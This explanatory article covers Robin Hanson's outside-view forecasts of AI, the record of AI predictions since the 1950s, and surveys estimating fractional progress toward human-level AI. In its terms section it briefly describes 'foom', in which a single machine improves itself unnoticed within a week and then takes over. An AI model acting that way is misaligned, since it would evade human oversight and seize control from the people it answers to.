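# Robin Hanson's outside-view forecasts of AI and the record of AI predictions

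## Hanson and the outside view

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University. Since the 1990s he has argued that people should forecast artificial intelligence from long historical records of how quickly research fields have moved, how big single innovations tend to be, and how the world economy has grown. He gives much less weight to whichever AI systems are new and impressive at the time. On this basis he has long held the unusual view that AI able to do what people do is probably a century or more away, but that once it exists, the world economy could double in months.

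Hanson worked in AI before he turned to economics. As a graduate student at the University of Chicago in the early 1980s, he read articles by Douglas Lenat about Eurisko, a program meant to discover its own rules of thumb, and press reports that AI was about to transform the economy. He more or less believed them, he recalled on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In 1984 he left for Silicon Valley with master's degrees in physics and philosophy. From 1985 to 1993 he did AI research at the Lockheed AI Center and then at NASA Ames, according to his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*. The transformation did not come, and Hanson wrote that he had been "quite wrong" in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a magazine's collection of expert forecasts from the period when the text generator GPT-3 was news. He added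 that demos like those that had attracted him had appeared every decade since 1950.

He then took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and became an economist. His faculty page, George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, gives most space to prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Hanson has worked on these markets since 1988, and he helped design an early one inside a company and several for US defense and intelligence research agencies. He also proposed "futarchy," a form of government that would rely on them. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he works out what a society of copied human minds would be like.

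### Two ways to forecast

Hanson's method centers on a distinction from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. People rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

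The error is clearest in plans. A building goes up on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but there are many of them. With ten independent hazards at 5 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 percent. A planner who imagines the work step by step never calculates this. Adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the original. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. They noted that it often appears even when people are penalized for underestimating, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain all of it. They suggested asking how long similar projects usually take.

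Taking an inside view means forecasting a case from its own details, plans and causes, while taking an outside view means forecasting it from how similar past cases turned out. Those past cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred among them. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo blamed the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts.

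The standard illustration is one of Kahneman's own projects, which he describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, a book excerpt. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage onward. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox knew these figures but had not connected them to the question when he gave his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later,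 but no one ever used it.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. His general argument for the outside view is that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of the range to expect and can show that an inside view is far outside it. He also points out that the team had extrapolated from the time its first two chapters took, but those chapters were easier than the rest, and the team wrote them when it was most committed.

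### The procedure and its limits

Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps, with book sales as their example.

1. Choose a reference class. For a new book this might be the same author's earlier books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broad class gives better statistics, but its members may have little in common with the case at hand. A narrow class is a closer match and may be too small to show the full range of outcomes.
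2. Take the distribution of outcomes in that class. Suppose that such books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The editor admires the manuscript and expects 12,000.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, a crude value for ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
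5. Move the estimate toward the class average: forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average). Here that gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

This procedure still uses the inside view but weights it by its track record. The forecast is the class average if ρ is 0 and the editor's opinion if ρ is 1. As ρ rises, uncertainty shrinks more slowly than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8 percent.

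Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, brought the method into public planning. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reduces it to three steps: choose a class of past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and estimate where the new project falls in that distribution. In his database, rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast and drew 51.4 percent fewer passengers. The planner of a new line can start from those figures without knowing what will go wrong.

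Rail lines have many precedents, but Flyvbjerg concedes that an outside view may miss outcomes beyond anything in the historical record, and that the right reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky went further, writing that some forecasting problems are essentially unique, such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. For these, the expert has only information about the particular case. The arrival of human-level AI looks like the same type of problem, since it has never happened before. As a partial solution, Kahneman and Tversky suggested restating the question as one that has precedents. For example, someone estimating the cost of a novel product can use records of how far development projects in general exceed their budgets.

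Much of Hanson's work on AI amounts to a search for restatements of this kind. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations have taken. He has since tried several reference classes and comparisons, including the progress AI researchers saw in their own fields over twenty years, earlier waves of excitement about AI, and the rare occasions when the world economy began to grow much faster.

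Different reference classes give different answers, and two forecasters can each insist on their own. The essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* coined the name "reference class tennis" for this stalemate. In a reply to that essay, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He wrote that what matters is the kind of abstraction a forecaster uses and how well grounded it is. His own 2012 estimate shows how blurred the line can be, since he calls it an outside view though it extrapolates from AI's past pace, much as Kahneman's team extrapolated from its first chapters.

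### Terms

Human-level AI, broadly defined, is AI that can do nearly all the mental tasks people do. Forecasters define it differently, and their dates can be compared only if their definitions are comparable. The magazine asked Hanson about "artificial general intelligence," which it defined as a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the same phrase for AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, a less demanding standard. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Hanson suggested an economic milestone, the point at which computers and software earn as much income as human workers.

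Benchmarks and time horizons are two common measures of current AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80 percent horizon would normally be shorter, so a time horizon must be reported with its success rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicts that the measure will mean little once horizons at 80 percent reliability pass one month.

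Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Hanson explained why it matters for timing in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Suppose the expected wait for human-level AI is two hundred years. If it will come from a single breakthrough that could happen in any year, the chance is half a percent every year, including next year, and Hanson grants that this might be high enough to justify preparing now. If it requires thousands of small steps, the process will take two hundred years, give or take 10 percent, and human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive next year.

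An em, or brain emulation, is software that copies the signal processing of a particular human brain. Hanson described how to make one in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to locate and identify each part of each neuron, model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. If the scan and the models were good enough, the em would respond as the original person would. Hanson guessed that emulation was the best chance of reaching advanced machine intelligence within a century, because it would not require a theory of how the mind works.

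Foom is a rapid, local rise in which one initially small AI project overtakes the rest of the world. In the most extreme version Hanson describes, a single machine improves itself repeatedly within a week, unnoticed, and then takes over. He argued about foom at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-blogger at the time, who thought it much more likely than Hanson did. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates the written exchange to late 2008 and a second, live debate to June 2011.

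### Four claims

People often treat Hanson's view of AI as a single position, for or against. It contains at least four claims.

1. On timing, Hanson wrote in 2012 that at current rates of progress human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.
2. On smoothness, he argued in 2019 that progress in AI, as in other technologies, comes mostly from many small advances, with a bigger one once in a while.
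3. On concentration, he argued in 2008 that the gains from the next great economic transition would spread over many parties, with only moderate inequality between them and no small project taking over the world.
4. On growth, he wrote in 2008 that a transition like the farming and industrial revolutions, with machine intelligence as its likeliest cause, would soon have the world economy doubling every week to a month, where it then took about fifteen years.

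Hanson's wording has shifted a little over the years. In the GPT-3-era forecast, he put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, but was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. The same piece describes an economy that doubles every few months, or perhaps faster. He told AI Impacts that foom was possible but less likely than many people thought. The published opening of the 2008 article said that he expected an economic break more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson said this was put "a bit too boldly". The last draft he had sent to the magazine said that a break as dramatic as the earlier ones "may" come.

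The claims can fail separately. AI could reach human level within a few years through many small improvements, which would refute the timing claim but not the smoothness claim. If one laboratory made a very large advance that its rivals copied within months, that would count against smoothness, but the gains might still end up widely spread. The growth claim is about what happens after machines can do most important mental work, so neither an early nor a late arrival would refute it. Hanson said in IEEE Spectrum that his forecast of rapid growth does not depend on how fast machines reach that level.

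## Predictions of AI breakthroughs from the 1950s to the early 2010s

When Hanson wrote that exciting AI demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, he was drawing on a familiar story. AI researchers promise thinking machines within about twenty years, the machines fail to arrive, and a new generation makes the same promise. If the story is accurate, nearly all past AI forecasts were premature, and they can serve as the reference class for an outside view of new ones. But the record is more mixed, since some famous predictions came true decades late, others were wrong about more than the date, and one of the most quoted may be a journalist's invention.

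### The founders

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with about a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted."

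No machine had passed the Turing test by 2000. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a simplified version in which each judge talked to a single partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, and real humans 67 percent of the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people play the harder three-party game that Turing had described. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 percent of the time when it was prompted to act like an introverted young person who used slang. With minimal instructions, its rate was 36 percent, which was above Turing's threshold, while the slightly older GPT-4o's was 21 percent. This evidence suggests that Turing's prediction was about 25 years too early.

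Turing's memory estimate, however, was far too low, since one of the models that passed, Llama-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). His threshold was also less demanding than it sounds. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention, and it fooled 23 percent of them.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the first AI researchers, made predictions with shorter deadlines. Simon delivered their joint talk in 1957, and it appeared in print the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes long extracts from the talk, with four predictions for the next ten years.

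1. A computer "will be the world's chess champion," unless the rules exclude it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after forty years instead of ten. Simon himself noted that he was off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.
2. A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem." In the early 1960s one reviewer hailed a computer's proof about isosceles triangles as new. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, traced the same proof to Pappus, around the year 300. When computers first met the prediction depends on what counts as important and on how much of the work the machine must do. An early candidate is the four-color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, nine years after the deadline, with a computer checking the many cases.
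3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value." This has no clear date of success or failure. Simon already knew of a computer in Illinois that composed music, and a "competent judge" had told him the results were interesting.
4. Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of what such programs do. This was wrong in substance. It concerned what psychologists would do, and most of them went on writing other kinds of theory.

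The chess and theorem predictions came true late. The reasoning behind them held up less well. Simon and Newell thought they were learning the rules of thumb people use to solve problems and could program computers to use them too, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions on much faster hardware.

Their colleagues missed even shorter deadlines. Dreyfus quotes Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, as saying in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1957 Edwin Reifler promised that a device able to read a whole printed page at a glance would exist in about two years. In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected such failed forecasts, relayed a more careful estimate of five years for a reliable print reader, which also proved too early.

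Simon's best-known forecast dates from 1960, though many accounts give 1965. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some unstructured problem solving. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do every job, so Simon was still predicting that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, which was badly wrong.

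The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts over time. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, which implies a date between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 15 years later than his central estimate in 1959.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved." Both statements were too optimistic, though neither gave a year. The quotation people remember comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of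 an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach, who called Turing "Ronald" and described Shakey, a robot that could barely manage straight corridors, as almost ready to explore the moon. Darrach also wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's schedule wishful and asked for fifteen years, but that claim is no more reliable than the rest of the article.

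### From Michie's survey to Kurzweil

Most early AI papers gave no forecast, so the famous quotations may not represent what the field believed. The earliest survey dates from 1972. Donald Michie published it in 1973, with answers from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, 50 years after the survey, so the majority had predicted it too early, though the largest single group had correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

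Official reviews had also turned pessimistic. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect," and the US government canceled its translation projects. James Lighthill's 1973 report was the British government's basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. The American committee was right about the immediate future, but neither review settled what computers would do in the long run.

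In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The ten years passed without such machines. The project is a standard example of AI hype, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Some of these worked. One that configured computer orders was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The boom drew Hanson to Silicon Valley. It disappointed people who expected AI to transform the economy, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because few experts were making such forecasts.

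The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three published individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, object that this kind of argument treats AI as a matter of "grind," meaning steady work and money. Grind is fairly predictable, but if AI also needs new ideas, matching the brain's computing power does not give a date for AI, and forecasters who relied on hardware often failed to show that it would.

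The inventor Ray Kurzweil combined hardware trends with something close to an outside view. He observed that many computing technologies had improved exponentially, put AI in the same class, and inferred that it would too. His reference class led to much earlier dates than Hanson's. Armstrong and Sotala quote his prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029." If the five-minute test of 2025 counts, the prediction came true four years before his deadline. In the quoted sentence, Kurzweil does not specify how long the test should last or how expert the judges should be, and he could still be wrong under a stricter version.

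### Sceptics

Dreyfus wrote his attack on AI two years before Simon's 1967 deadline for a computer chess champion. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," he wrote, and he reported that Newell and Simon's own program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He was right that a computer champion would not arrive by 1967, but his theory of why chess was so hard committed him to much more than that.

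Dreyfus observed that a human chess player considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving, yet notices at once that a rook is undefended. If the player had found the rook by a fast unconscious search, it would be odd to then switch to slow, deliberate calculation. Dreyfus concluded that people first "zero in" on a promising area, using a vague awareness of the whole board, and only then count out moves. A computer can only count out moves, so it must either examine a number of possibilities that grows exponentially or use rules to discard some, and the rules will sometimes discard the best move. More careful rules become circular, because to decide whether a piece is in danger, the program must assess other features of the position, which themselves depend on which pieces are in danger.

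Dreyfus therefore classed chess and Go among the activities that computers could handle "to only a small extent." He conceded that a machine could in principle calculate every possibility in chess. But he wrongly assumed that a machine had to either solve the problem the way people do or search more of the game than any practical computer could, and Deep Blue did neither. He was therefore wrong that the approach could not work, although Simon and Newell had predicted the wrong date for a computer chess champion.

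He was even more pessimistic about ordinary language, riddles and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns. He wrote that significant progress on these would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort," of which the brain was the only example. The language models that now pass for human run on digital computers, so this prediction was also wrong in substance.

Muehlhauser finds Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and reads "digital computer" in his report as shorthand for a computer running the explicit, rule-based programs of the time. This reading fits Dreyfus's diagnosis of the programs he examined, but it fits less well with his classification, in which the column for suitable programs has "None" for everyday language. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made his critique one of the five case studies in *The errors, insights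 and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Muehlhauser counts them among those who think Dreyfus got much right. Seymour Papert of MIT, whose reply is in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, saw "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess.

Some forecasters also overestimated how long computers would take to beat people at Go. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the author of a leading Go program, guessed about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

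The sceptics who did best made fewer claims about what was impossible. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future." He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need computers in which no single component had a simple, describable function. This fairly describes the neural networks that eventually did both, though they run as software on conventional machines.

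### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to count AI predictions instead of relying on anecdotes. For their study, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onward. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to use his judgment to assign a year to vague phrases such as "during this century".

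The predicted dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by fifty years. The predictions did cluster modestly at 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 labeled expert and 13 of the 33 labeled non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect this, because people become good at judgments when they get quick feedback, and nobody forecasting the first human-level AI had received any.

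They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law," the idea that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the estimated death, so the data did not support the law.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) found no column in the public data that recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. They agreed that this was an error. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' fields, separating researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) from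 other AI researchers.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but people who worked on general intelligence expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, perhaps because those who think it is near are more likely to take up the work.

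Grace's project reanalyzed the data in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It used 65 predictions, after removing duplicates, survey summaries, entries collected in a biased way and statements about something other than general AI, and adding a few that the original search had missed. There was almost no correlation (0.13) between when people made a prediction and how many years away they put AI. Later predictions would have given shorter waits if forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, but this is a weak test because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The reanalysis also confirmed the result on lifespans, with a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

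The median prediction put AI about 30 years away. This matches what the writer Scott Alexander calls Platt's Law in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the observation that AI always seems to be about 30 years away. A date 30 years away is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

The founders stand out because all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the 30-year median. If each prediction were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. But the six came from a small community whose members knew one another's views, so they were not fully independent.

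### Why early dates then need not mean early dates now

Failed predictions of AI are weaker evidence than their number suggests for the common argument that AI forecasts have always been too early, so today's probably are too. This is partly because confident forecasts get published and quoted, while doubts often go unrecorded. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. The collection of forecasts is also slanted. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70 percent of them came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search for forecasts, had strong ties to the last two.

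Until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts of its arrival that can be marked wrong are those that gave too early a date. By 2012, a prediction of human-level AI by 1990 had failed, but a prediction of 2090 could fail only if AI arrived sooner. All 15 failures in the data were therefore bound to err in the same direction, whatever the forecasters' biases. The 95 predictions also all concern a single event, so they are not 95 separate tests of forecasting skill.

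Vague wording leaves still fewer usable cases. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to score old long-range forecasts of many kinds and found that they were often too imprecise to judge. One of many examples in AI is the pioneer John McCarthy's 1977 statement that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years," a range so wide that nobody alive at the time could expect to see it refuted.

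Narrower milestones offer a better test because they can arrive either early or late. The chess champion that Simon and Newell predicted took four times as long as they expected, and the machine that Turing predicted took one and a half times as long. AlphaGo took about a fifth of the time that Coulom had guessed, so no single correction fits all three forecasts. In 2012, Kurzweil's Turing test date was 17 years away, and applying Simon's factor of four would have moved it to 2080. More recent surveys have also predicted dates that were too late. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI reached sooner than researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected, and none that it reached later.

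There is still reason to be cautious about confident dates. The founders were experts with real successes, yet they were wrong by decades about tasks as limited as chess and reading print. An outsider could have foreseen some of these errors. Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study in the 1960s he might have been swept up in the optimism, but that after more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone predicting a date for AI should be much less certain of it. Greater uncertainty widens the range of possible dates in both directions, so it counts against confident forecasts of a century or more as well as those of twenty years.

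## Estimating the distance left from the distance covered

In August 2012 Hanson estimated how far AI had come, whereas most early forecasters had estimated when it would arrive. He had just presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. Twenty-one years earlier he had presented one on probability at the field's main international conference, and someone in the audience had asked, "How can this be AI, since it uses math?" By 2012 AI researchers took probability for granted. Hanson guessed that in twenty years the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance from where they started to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. The few other veterans he asked at the conference roughly agreed.

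Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to other researchers he met at talks and workshops, and added their answers to his post. He looked for people with about twenty years' experience in a subfield and asked what share of the distance to human level it had covered in that time, and whether progress was speeding up. He also asked them to judge the field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. Anyone looking back can pick an area that made great progress and call that the field, which would make progress in AI as a whole look faster than it was.

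A forecast of this type is a fractional-progress estimate. If a subfield covered a share f of the distance in T years, its average speed was f/T a year, and a share 1 − f remains. At a constant speed:

years left = T(1 − f)/f

With T = 20, an answer of 5 percent implies 380 more years, 10 percent implies 180 and 20 percent implies 80. When the share is small, the forecast is very sensitive to the expert's answer. Raising the answer from 5 to 10 percent shortens the forecast by 200 years, while raising it from 20 to 25 percent shortens it by only 20.

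The table applies the formula to each answer, counting from the year Hanson recorded it.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change in pace | Years left at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and others at the conference | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticeable | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable | 380 |
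| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer recorded | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer recorded | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer recorded | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
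| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer recorded | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already at human level | No answer recorded | 0 |
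| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer recorded | Over 3,980 |

Some answers do not fit the question. Computers had matched or beaten people at constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey many rules at once, as in drawing up a timetable) before the twenty years began. Meese studies human vision, and it is unclear what human-level ability would mean in such a science. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) leaves the row for Peter Norvig of Google blank. Norvig had given Hanson a sensible description of the field but no percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that deeper question answering had far to go, and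 that search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages.

With answers this far apart, the forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster combines them. If one expert says 1 percent and another says 20 percent, the average share is 10.5 percent, which leaves 170 years, but the average of their two implied waits is 1,030 years. A median avoids this problem because the middle answer is the same whether the forecaster ranks shares or waits.

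A forecaster must also decide how many subfields have to reach human level before AI as a whole does. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that half of them would take two to four centuries at the reported pace, and that broad human-level AI would take longer because it probably needs most of them. If it has to wait for the slowest subfield, Husfeldt's answer alone implies a wait of thousands of years. But a method that works in many subfields at once could bring human-level AI much sooner than the median implies, and asking people about their own specialties is a poor way to detect such a method.

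### If progress speeds up

Suppose a subfield has covered 10 percent of the distance in twenty years, an average of half a percent a year, and that its speed doubles every five years from then on. After t more years it will have covered a further 0.005 × (5/ln 2) × (2^(t/5) − 1) of the distance. Setting this equal to the remaining 0.9 gives t ≈ 23.5 years, compared with 180 years at a constant rate.

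| Share covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant rate | Years left if the rate doubles every 20 years | Years left if the rate doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 122 | 41 |
| 5% | 380 | 76 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 57 | 23.5 |
| 20% | 80 | 38 | 18 |

Even if the rate of progress doubles only once every twenty years, most of the wait disappears. The percentages also matter much less when the rate is growing. At a constant rate, answers of 1 and 20 percent give forecasts 1,900 years apart, but if the rate doubles every five years, the forecasts are about 23 years apart. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether the pace is changing, and Hanson has little evidence about that. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts four respondents who saw progress getting faster, three who saw no change, two who saw it slowing, and six who did not answer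 or whom Hanson may not have asked.

The dates are more informative than the totals. Nobody reported a speed-up in 2012, but three of the four people who commented on the pace in 2015 and 2016 did, and all three said it had happened within the previous five years. An average over twenty years hides a recent change like that. If robotics had covered 2 percent of the distance in the first fifteen years and 3 percent in the last five, Legault's answer would still be 5 percent and the formula would still give 380 years. At the speed of the last five years, the remaining 95 percent would take about 158 years.

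Respondents may also have disagreed about what acceleration means. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that some might expect steady exponential growth without calling it acceleration. For example, a field that stood at 2.5 percent of human ability twenty years ago and has doubled every ten years since would now stand at 10 percent. A researcher could truthfully report that it had covered about 8 percent of the distance at a steady pace. The formula would then give 240 more years, but if the doubling continued, the field would reach human level in 33.

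### A larger sample

Grace had noticed that experts who gave a date for human-level AI tended to put it thirty or forty years away, while the answers Hanson collected implied centuries. One possible reason was that asking people directly for a date leads them to take the inside view. Another was that Hanson had spoken to only a few people, face to face, and their answers agreed with his own. Grace and Muehlhauser had already written about how to run a bigger version of the survey.

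*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey asked a random subset of respondents a version of Hanson's question. They were to say where their area stood when they started working in it, where it stood now, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level ability at the tasks the area studies. The survey did not require respondents to have twenty years of experience. They could also name a recent label such as "deep learning" as their area, so Hanson's rule about old definitions did not apply.

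AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses and dropped those that put progress at 100 percent or more. It then applied the constant-rate formula to both surveys and counted the years left from 2020. For example, an answer of 5 percent given to Hanson in 2012 implies 400 years in total. Subtracting the 20 years already covered and the 8 years from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372.

| Respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 |
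|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Narrower subfields | 70 | 44 |

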